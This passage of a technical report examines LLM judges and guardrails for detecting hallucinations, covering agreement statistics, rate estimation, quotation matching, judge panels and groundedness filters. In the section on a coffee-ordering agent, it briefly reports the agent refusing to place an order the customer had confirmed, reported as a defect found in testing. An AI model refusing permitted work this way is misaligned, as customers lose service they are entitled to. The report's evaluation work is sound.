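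One claim in PARCEL describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The court's decision doesn't use those words, but it names the section of New York's traffic law that covers this offense. PARCEL labels the claim as unmentioned, but most AI judges passed it. Demir and Canbaz conclude that the judges relied on their legal knowledge instead of the text, which is a fair reading under the benchmark's strict rule. The label is debatable, though, because a lawyer might reasonably call the claim a correct paraphrase.

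Judges can also find errors beyond those planted in a benchmark. In Liu and colleagues' test, the agents found more than 10 citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. A scoring program that checked only for the planted errors would count these as false alarms.

Using an LLM to label the test data causes a larger problem because it can inflate the judge's measured accuracy. Chen and colleagues added three examples to their judge's prompt and found it 93.0% accurate against an LLM judge's labels, but only 73.8% accurate against human labels. The LLM labels apparently came from the same model with the simpler prompt, so the higher score mostly measures how consistent the model is across the two prompts. Random label errors lower measured accuracy, which fell to 65.6% when the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random.

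### Agreement with people

The main argument for LLM judges is that they agree with people much better than older automatic measures do. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPT-4o-mini judge with ROUGE, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference. Three people marked 200 short answers as right or wrong. The task was to check whether answers were correct, not whether a source supported them.

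| Method | Recall on wrong answers | Precision | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 95.7% | 73.6% | 0.723 |
| ROUGE | 95.7% | 40.1% | 0.142 |

The agreement figures match Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The published scores fit a sample with 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones. Each method caught 67 of the wrong answers, but the judge also flagged 24 right answers as wrong, while ROUGE flagged 100. ROUGE penalizes correct answers that use different words from the reference.

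The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed. It still affects how well hallucination detectors appear to work. Some detectors score how likely an answer is to be wrong, based on how low a probability the model assigned to its words. One such detector gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one 85.2% of the time when ROUGE supplied the labels, but only 58.4% of the time when the LLM judge did.

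Results from medicine are also fairly favorable. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Researchers who compared judges with experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but it varied considerably between tasks. The studies used different measures, including percentage agreement, correlation and kappa, so their results are hard to combine.

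The clinical judges described earlier passed roughly half or more of the answers that experts had failed. When most answers are good, a judge can miss many of the bad ones and still score high on overall agreement or plain accuracy.

*SLMJURY*, a study of 16 small judges by Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), had judges compare solutions to grade-school math problems with the correct answers. Two models had written the solutions, and 95.5% of one model's and 82.5% of the other's were correct, so a judge that accepted every solution would have been 89.0% accurate. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest judge, scored 89.2% when it gave quick verdicts. It may have caught some wrong solutions and rejected some correct ones, but its accuracy is no evidence that it could tell them apart. Phi-4, a larger judge, scored 98.5%.

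In the second example, the researchers compared the judges with human experts on ratings of 1,600 summaries, counting a score of 4 or 5 as favorable.

| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.0% | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.7% | 0.350 |

The two judges were almost equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-1.5B agreed with the experts barely more often than chance would predict. By the kappa formula, its expected accuracy by chance was about 67%, compared with about 52% for Qwen3-14B. A chance level that high usually means the judge gave most summaries the most common rating.

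Agreement on one task is also a poor predictor of agreement on another. Phi-4 was the best of the 16 judges at marking answers right or wrong, with 89.6% accuracy across eight benchmarks, but it came ninth when Laddha and colleagues compared the judges' ratings of conversations with those of two much larger models. Instructions can change a judge's standards. A prompt to be lenient lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 points, apparently because the model accepted more wrong answers, but lowered Qwen3-14B's by only 0.1.

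### Warnings that never reached the gate

A system can also miss problems that its judge has noticed. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program held test conversations with the agent, and an LLM judge scored each one on understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalization. The judge could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate decided whether the conversation passed.

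In one batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate failed none of the conversations. Not all of the defects were hallucinations. The agent sometimes reported items in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered, and sometimes it refused to place an order after the customer had clearly confirmed it.

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote bug notes about 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had no category for such problems, and in 113 of the 114 cases the judge marked the conversation down for brand voice.

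None of this affected the gate, because the developers had never connected it to the judge's scores or notes. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded.

The gate's recall of zero in the batch of 100 therefore doesn't measure the judge's own recall, which is unknown because Zhang and colleagues didn't have people confirm every note. Connecting the notes to the gate would be an easy improvement, but it would also create false alarms if many of the notes were mistaken. Some defects would still be hard to catch, because the judge tended to miss problems that required comparing several turns and to notice those visible in a single reply, such as the wrong language.

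The study also shows that high agreement between people can hide missed defects. Two annotators independently reviewed 80 conversations and agreed on 72, or 90%. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so the second annotator did not flag 7 of the 15 that the first had flagged. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements involved real defects, so even careful human review can undercount defects.

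### Estimating the true hallucination rate

The number of answers a judge flags doesn't directly show how common hallucinations are, because the judge misses some hallucinations and flags some answers that have none. Suppose a judge with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 12% checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are hallucinated. It would flag 60 of the hallucinated answers and 108 of the other 900, for a total of 168.

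| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Faithful answers | 108 | 792 | 900 |
| Total | 168 | 832 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 16.8% of the answers, although only 10% are hallucinated. It also passes 40 fabrications, which make up nearly 5% of the answers that users would see as checked.

If the recall and false alarm rate are known, the true rate can be recovered. The share of flagged answers has two parts:

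flagged share = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.168 − 0.12) ÷ (0.60 − 0.12), or 0.048 ÷ 0.48, which gives the correct 10%. The formula can estimate how many fabrications the judge passed, but it can't identify those 40.

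The formula divides by zero when recall equals the false alarm rate, meaning the judge flags hallucinated and faithful answers equally often. The estimate is unstable when the two rates are close. If a judge is better than chance but the share of answers it flags is lower than the assumed false alarm rate, the estimate is negative, so at least one input must be wrong or the sample too small.

In an extreme case, the ordering agent's gate flagged nothing, even though people had found 23 defects. With no flags, the formula can't give a positive estimate for any judge better than chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that never fails anything gives no information about the true rate. They also give an example in which a gate flags 10% of conversations and has a recall of 20%. The true rate would be 50% if the gate raised no false alarms and 33% if its false alarm rate were 5%. They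 present this only as an illustration because they hadn't measured the false alarm rate.

Even in the ordinary example, small errors in the inputs change the estimate. If the developers believed the false alarm rate was 10% instead of 12%, they would estimate a true rate of 13.6%, and if they believed it was 15%, they would estimate 4%. Chance adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points in either direction, even if both rates are known exactly.

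Using recall from a published benchmark in the formula is risky because the benchmark's hallucinations may differ in kind from those in real use. Suppose the judge's 60% recall came from a benchmark, but the judge catches only 40% of hallucinations in real use. It would flag 148 of the 1,000 answers, and the formula would estimate the true rate at 5.8%. The developers would believe that hallucinations were little more than half as common as they are.

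It is safer to measure both rates on a random sample of the system's own answers, including those the judge passed. That takes a lot of labeling when hallucinations are rare. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, a sample of 200 would contain only about 20 of them, so a measured recall of 60% could easily be wrong by 20 points.

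## Guardrails that check the judge

Measuring a judge's error rates doesn't improve its verdicts, so developers add guardrails, which check a model's output or the judge's verdict before anyone relies on either. The guardrails that need the least computing are ordinary programs, which can't hallucinate. Others change the judge's input, add more judges, or run the text through a separate filter.

### Searching the source for a quotation

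A program can check whether a judge invented a quotation by searching the source for the quoted words. This only works if the judge has to supply an excerpt for every claim it accepts, because otherwise it can accept one without quoting anything.

A plain text search is too strict, however, because models often quote real text inexactly. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, ran into this problem while building a collection of 1,915 questions and answers about Canadian federal law. The LLM Nemotron 3 Ultra answered each question from the text of a statute and quoted the provisions it relied on, but it often joined pieces of a provision that are not next to each other.

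Quotations from statutes can easily skip text. One act defines a term with the opening words "non-Canadian means", then lists lettered paragraphs. Someone who needs only paragraph (b), on foreign corporations, will naturally quote the opening words and then (b), leaving out (a). Every word is genuine, but the joined text appears nowhere in the act, so a search for the exact text would wrongly flag the quotation as invented.

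Xu and colleagues therefore sort quotations into six tiers and discard any question with a quotation in the last two.

| Tier | What the program finds | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same characters in the source | Yes |
| Normalized | The same text, ignoring spacing and marks for bold or italics | Yes |
| Cleaned | The same text, also ignoring quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation | Yes |
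| Assembled | Separate fragments, each of which is in the source word for word | Yes |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments | No |
| Unsupported | None of the above | No |

The researchers also used the tiers to check a small model they had trained on the collection. With the statute in its prompt, the model produced 344 quotations across 195 test answers. Of these, 68.9% matched the statute exactly or differed only in spacing, and the program counted 80.2% as genuine after including the other accepted tiers. A plain search would have rejected 31.1% of the quotations, more than a third of them wrongly.

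When the researchers withheld the statute, the model still produced 273 quotations, and the program couldn't trace 83.2% of them. This is the failure that quotation matching handles best. The matching costs almost nothing to run because it needs no further model calls.

The assembled tier has a loophole. Suppose a source says, "The drug reduced readmissions. It did not reduce deaths." A judge could join "The drug reduced" to "deaths", and both fragments would pass. A program can require longer fragments in their original order, but "It did … reduce deaths" would still meet that rule despite omitting "not".

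A genuine quotation may not fully support a claim, as Claude Opus 5's answers to clinical questions showed. Xu and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge read the whole statute and grade the reasoning in a sample of the answers that passed the text search. Quotation matching can remove invented quotations, but a model still has to check for entailment errors.

### Real words in the wrong role

Matching is less reliable for single values, such as names, dates and amounts, because a short value can appear in a source for an unrelated reason. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) measured this for AI agents that fill in the details of a software command, for example to book a flight. It counted a value as hallucinated if the user had neither stated nor implied it.

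Of the grounded values, 73.2% appeared in the conversation word for word or after simple normalization. So did 51.1% of the hallucinated ones.

Suppose a user asks for a flight to Sydney and mentions a sister who lives in Melbourne. If the agent enters Melbourne as the departure city, a text search will find the word in the conversation, even though the user never said where the trip starts. Text searches also often miss correct values. If the user asks to leave "tomorrow", the agent should enter a date that appears nowhere in the conversation, so the search won't find it.

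A check that flagged every value missing from the conversation would catch 48.9% of the hallucinated values and wrongly flag 26.8% of the grounded ones, a balanced accuracy of about 61%. The results were similar for a second set of tasks with unfamiliar tools, where the check would catch 43.3% of the hallucinated values and wrongly flag 18.7% of the grounded ones.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh propose a different check, a small trained add-on that reads the agent's internal state while it writes the command. The add-on scored a command with a hallucinated value above other commands 96.6% of the time, versus 91.5% for a separate judge of similar size trained on the same examples. In one test, it added 58 milliseconds per command, while the separate judge took 884. Its accuracy advantage nearly disappeared with a different base model on unfamiliar tools, where the two scored 64.9% and 63.0%. The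 add-on also needs access to the model's internals, which companies selling access to a model usually don't provide.

Their study also shows that how much a guardrail disrupts an agent's work depends on the feedback the agent gets after a block. When the agent received only a notice that it had hallucinated, 9.4% of correct commands were blocked. When the notice identified the faulty value, the share fell to 2.9%, and the agent recovered from 37.0% of blocks instead of 23.9%.

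### Matching values and checking sums

A program can look for the value's role as well as the value. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe such a system at the software company FlowX.AI, where they work. In their example, an AI agent reads the total from an insurance document, and the program scores the result:

confidence = 0.30 × exact match + 0.40 × correct label nearby + 0.15 × valid format + 0.15 × plausible size

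If the agent reports €1,234.56 and the document has that figure right after "Total Due:", every part of the score is 1, and so is the confidence. If the agent swaps two digits and reports €1,243.56, only the format and size checks pass, so the confidence falls to 0.30. The label has the largest weight because it shows that the figure is the total and not, for example, the tax. The program can also add up the individual items and compare the sum with the total.

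The researchers tested the idea publicly with a simpler version that used exact matching, approximate matching and arithmetic. They ran it on 2,700 texts from RAGTruth, the benchmark of natural hallucinations. AUROC is the chance that the program rates a hallucinated text as riskier than a faithful one.

| Type of text | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions based on structured data | 95.2% | 65.4% | 0.667 |
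| Summaries | 47.5% | 26.6% | 0.575 |
| Answers to questions | 91.2% | 20.7% | 0.569 |
| All texts | 84.2% | 41.5% | 0.640 |

The program had high recall, but it flagged most of the items it checked. Its false alarm rate, calculated from the published figures, was about 64%. Approximate matching and arithmetic added little, since exact matching alone had an AUROC of 0.627.

Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that the check is weak on free text but call it strong on structured data, where its F1 was 0.776. That score is weak evidence, because their figures imply that about 64% of those texts contained a hallucination, so a program that flagged every text would have had an F1 of 0.78. The AUROC of 0.667 is a fairer guide, and it suggests only a modest ability to separate texts with hallucinations from texts without them. The check may well work better on invoices and claim forms, where every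 value has a label, but RAGTruth doesn't test that.

LLM judges did much better on the same texts, with an AUROC of 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging either judge's score with the program's lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.841 and 0.837, but raised a second measure, average precision, by about 0.01 for both. The researchers conclude that a simple average gives the weaker signal too much influence.

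They also tried withholding the texts with the lowest scores. Withholding the lowest-scoring half raised the share of faithful texts among the rest from 65.1% to 76.0%. Users would lose half the texts, and about a quarter of the rest would still contain a hallucination.

### Asking the judge to check again

The easiest thing to change about a judge is its instructions. Verma's page-grounded prompt for legal citations raised recall but also produced more false alarms, and tests at Google show the same trade-off. Jacovi and colleagues compared seven prompts on responses that humans had labeled. One asked for a label and an excerpt for each sentence, and another added a double-check.

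| Judge | Inaccurate responses accepted, without → with double-check | Accurate responses flagged, without → with double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.9% → 25.8% | 35.5% → 48.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.5% → 37.1% | 5.2% → 21.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% → 17.7% | 17.2% → 39.2% |

With the double-check, all three judges accepted fewer inaccurate responses but also flagged more of the accurate ones. The percentages fit a set of 62 inaccurate and 344 accurate responses, so GPT-4o caught nine more inaccurate responses and wrongly flagged 76 more accurate ones. Its balanced accuracy fell from about 75% to 72%. Claude's also fell, and Gemini's rose by less than two points. The double-check mostly made the judges stricter, which a developer could probably achieve more cheaply by changing the cut-off for a pass.

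Changing the prompt can sometimes bring a real improvement. For the newer version of the same benchmark, *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports results for GPT-5 with the old prompt and a slightly modified one. By the published scores, the new prompt cut the number of ungrounded responses GPT-5 accepted from 49 to 22 of 68, and its balanced accuracy rose from about 60% to 70%. But the number of grounded responses it wrongly flagged also rose, from 18 to 69 of 252, which is more than a quarter.

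### Showing the judge labeled mistakes

A judge may do better if it can see the errors people have found in other answers based on the same source. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) built a judge called FaithJudge on this idea in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Most of them worked at Vectara, a company that sells AI search and question-answering systems.

They tested it on FaithBench, which has ten labeled summaries of each article. To judge one summary, FaithJudge works as follows:

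1. The prompt contains the article and the other nine summaries.
2. For each of those nine, it shows which words annotators marked as hallucinated, the relevant part of the article, and whether they called the error unwanted, benign or questionable.
3. The judge reads the tenth summary, without its labels, and decides whether it is faithful.

The table compares each judge's balanced accuracy with its best result from three ordinary prompts. It covers only the summaries that annotators considered faithful or clearly hallucinated.

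| Judge | Best ordinary prompt | With labeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

The gains were large for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, which didn't improve. With the examples, o3-mini caught 81.3% of the clear hallucinations and flagged 13.3% of the faithful summaries. As the researchers added examples, its recall rose and its false alarms increased only slightly. This is a much better trade-off than the double-check gave the judges.

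The method also helped on RAGTruth, though less. Balanced accuracy rose from 75.1% to 85.1% for descriptions of structured data, from 80.3% to 84.9% for summaries, and from 81.6% to 85.4% for answers to questions.

The method probably works because models tend to make errors on the same parts of an article, so the errors marked in one summary show the judge where to look in the next. But the test may therefore overstate how well the method works, since some of the errors in the tenth summary may repeat ones that people had already marked. The results don't separate repeated errors from new ones.

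FaithJudge's main drawback is that it needs several labeled answers for each document it checks, so it suits a benchmark that uses the same articles for years but won't help a customer-service system that receives a new document every hour. It also inherits mistakes in the labels, and Tamber and colleagues noticed some in FaithBench.

Training can give a judge labeled examples that aren't tied to one document. Bai and colleagues trained two small judges to return the relevant sentences from the source, the type of error, a justification and a corrected claim. On their own benchmark, where a judge had to name the type of error, they averaged 90.9% and 92.3% across error types, compared with 64.7% for the best other model. On the real summaries in FRANK, where the judges only had to decide whether a summary was faithful, the better-documented result is 77.2%, against 76.5% for GPT-5. Most of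 the advantage came from learning the kinds of errors the researchers had planted. Even so, a program can check whether the sentences such a judge returns appear in the source, which it can't do with a bare verdict.

### What a panel can average out

Another common guardrail is to use several judges. Jacovi and colleagues used three, from different companies, partly because models tend to favor their own responses. In their results, a model rated its own responses 3.23% higher on average. If only one of the three judges favors a given model, averaging the scores cuts that advantage to about a third of its size.

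They chose the best prompt for each judge and compared the verdicts with human labels. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Judge | Inaccurate responses accepted | Accurate responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 of 62 | 39 of 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 of 62 | 18 of 344 |
| GPT-4o | 20 of 62 | 59 of 344 |

The benchmark averages the share of responses that each of the panel's three judges accepts, rather than having them vote on each response. On the validation set, the average is 82.0%, while people accepted 84.7%. The figures are close, even though the judges each accepted between a third and more than half of the inaccurate responses, because the panel's 116 false alarms roughly offset its 83 false acceptances. The two kinds of error didn't balance for every judge.

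Such errors don't always cancel out. In the newer version, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 of the 68 ungrounded responses and flagged 42 of the 252 grounded ones, while GPT-5 accepted 22 and flagged 69. Their average score would be 70.3%, more than eight points below the 78.8% of responses that people accepted. A company also can't use an average to decide which individual answers to block.

A panel may not be necessary for rankings. In another part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a judge compares short answers with known correct ones. A mixed panel of three models produced the same rankings as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so the benchmark uses the single judge.

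### Why shared errors limit a vote

A majority vote gives a verdict on each text, but it only helps where the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge on a panel misses 20 of 100 hallucinated claims. In one case, the misses are independent. In the other, all the judges miss the same nine claims, and each independently misses 11 of the remaining 91.

| Judges voting | Misses if errors are independent | Misses if nine claims fool every judge |
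|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | About 10 | About 13 |
| 9 | About 2 | About 9 |

A panel of nine judges almost eliminates the problem if their errors are independent. If the judges share errors, adding more of them can never bring the panel below nine misses.

A stricter rule would flag a claim if any judge flags it. With three judges, this would cut the misses in the second case to about nine, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each judge independently flags 10% of faithful claims, the three together would flag 27% of them.

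In this example, the correlation between any two judges' errors is about 0.39, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. That is realistic, since Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same average correlation among nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Those models labeled 1,000 pairs of short texts as entailed, neutral or contradicted, and the correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

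A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

For this panel, that is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The first five judges already provide almost 2.0, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on a second set of entailment pairs and on a set of questions about which of two hypotheses better fits a situation.

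| Test | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Entailment, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choice between two hypotheses | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the errors had been independent, the panel should have reached about 94% on the first set. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when they had access to the correct answers.

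Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs in the first set, and that label was wrong for 29 of them, so a system that treated unanimous labels as certain would have been wrong on about 9% of those pairs. In another 22 cases, every judge was wrong, but they did not all choose the same wrong label.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings, since a third of the pairs came from those people disagreed on most. If all nine judges chose a defensible minority reading, the test would count it as a shared mistake. Kohli allowed for this by grouping pairs by how much people disagreed, which explained only 6.8% of the gap on the first set with three groups and 13.5% with ten.

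The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels because nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on the second entailment set but scored 68.3% on the first, below the panel's 72.0%. A panel gives some protection against choosing the wrong judge. Testing the judges on a few hundred labeled examples would as well, and the system would then need only one model call per verdict instead of nine.

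Panels also had mixed results in the tests of FaithJudge. A vote among o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick beat the best single judge on three of four datasets, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, and lost by 1.6 points on the fourth. On the clear cases in FaithBench, o3-mini alone was right 84.0% of the time, but a vote among it and three weaker judges was right 80.2% of the time. A panel seems most useful when its members are about equally good.

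### Groundedness filters in products

A groundedness filter is a ready-made judge that a developer places between a model and its users. It compares the answer with the source and returns a score or verdict, which the application can use to block the answer or add a warning. The filter doesn't receive the first judge's rationale, so a quotation invented there can't affect its result, but it can still misinterpret the source.

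Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) is one of the most widely used hallucination detectors. Developers had downloaded it more than 3.5 million times by 2025, and Vectara uses it to rank over 130 LLMs by how often they hallucinate. The open version has only 110 million parameters, so it needs little compute. Tamber and colleagues tested it on four collections of human-labeled summaries, once on whole summaries and once on separate claims.

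| Collection | Balanced accuracy, whole summary | Balanced accuracy, separate claims |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | 76.6% | 73.2% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| TofuEval | 69.4% | 60.9% |
| FaithBench | 52.6% | 66.7% |

HHEM's result for whole summaries on FaithBench is barely better than guessing, but HHEM was one of the detectors used to choose that benchmark's difficult cases. Across the four collections, HHEM averaged 65.8% for whole summaries, compared with 77.4% for GPT-4o with the best prompt. HHEM did better than several larger models, so it may still be a sensible choice where an LLM judge would be too slow or expensive.

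These results come from the company that makes the filter, but they are more believable than most vendors' figures because they are unflattering and because Tamber and colleagues used them to argue for a replacement. Vectara's HHEM leaderboard also misranked LLMs. Among the ten models in FaithBench, it put 16 of the 45 possible pairs in the opposite order from the human labels, while FaithJudge reversed six.

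IBM's filter, Granite Guardian, checks for several kinds of risk, including ungrounded answers. In *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM reported that version 3.0 had an average AUROC of 0.854 on a group of older datasets, the second-best result among the models it compared. In an outside test of a later version, *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that version 3.3 had a balanced accuracy of 76.5% across a collection of datasets and 82.2% on the RAGTruth part. The paper's own competing model scored slightly lower overall, at 75.7%, so the comparison doesn't look biased against IBM.

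With a balanced accuracy of 76.5%, the filter still makes many mistakes. If it were equally accurate on hallucinated and faithful answers, and one answer in ten were hallucinated, nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA also offer groundedness checks, but the results for HHEM and Granite Guardian can't show how well those companies' checks work. Even among the filters with published results, accuracy varied by more than 20 points between collections, so developers need to test any filter on labeled answers from their own application.

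### Combining guardrails

Since each guardrail misses some errors, developers often use several. Răduță and colleagues argue that the share of errors that gets through all of them is the product of the shares each one misses. If a judge and a filter each miss 20% of hallucinated claims, 4% would get past both, but only if their errors are independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, about 10% would get past both, so the second check would catch half of what the first missed instead of four-fifths.

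The most useful combinations therefore pair checks that work differently. Two LLM judges often fail on the same claim, but a text search and an LLM judge are unlikely to. Running the search first also makes sense because it takes almost no compute.

The table compares these guardrails with three others from earlier experiments: meta-verification, which checks whether the faults a judge reports are real; Proof-Before-Preference, which makes a judge record its evidence before it decides; and escalation, which sends uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge or a person.

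| Guardrail | Invented support | Entailment errors | High scores for fabrications | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation matching | Catches invented quotations, but not invented paraphrases | No effect | Helps only if the judge quotes something that isn't there | Rejects genuine quotations if the matching is too strict |
| Value matching and arithmetic | Catches some invented names and figures | Catches sums that don't add up | Helps only with values it can check | False alarms on about 64% of faithful texts in RAGTruth |
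| Page-grounded prompt | Tells the judge not to invent wording, but nobody has measured whether it obeys | Catches more wrong pages | Not tested | 1.0 to 24.7 points more false alarms |
| Double-check by the same judge | Not measured separately | Catches more errors overall | Not tested | 13 to 22 points more false alarms |
| Labeled errors from the same source | Not measured separately | Large improvement for five of the six judges tested | Not tested | People must label several answers to each source |
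| Panel of judges | Helps if most judges don't share the invention | Helps if most judges don't share the error | Reduces one model's bias toward its own writing | One model call per judge |
| Groundedness filter | Can't see the rationale, but may catch the claim it was used to justify | Catches some and adds its own | Catches some | False alarms, and labeled answers to test it |
| Meta-verification | Catches invented faults | Checks whether a reported fault justifies the verdict | Misses faults the judge didn't report | Expert grades for training, and extra model calls |
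| Proof-Before-Preference | Can preserve an invented quotation | Not measured | Reduces the influence of labels and confident wording | Extra steps and many more ties |
| Escalation by confidence | Helps only if the judge is unsure | Helps only if the judge is unsure | Misses confident errors | A stronger judge for the uncertain cases, 31.5% of them in one test |
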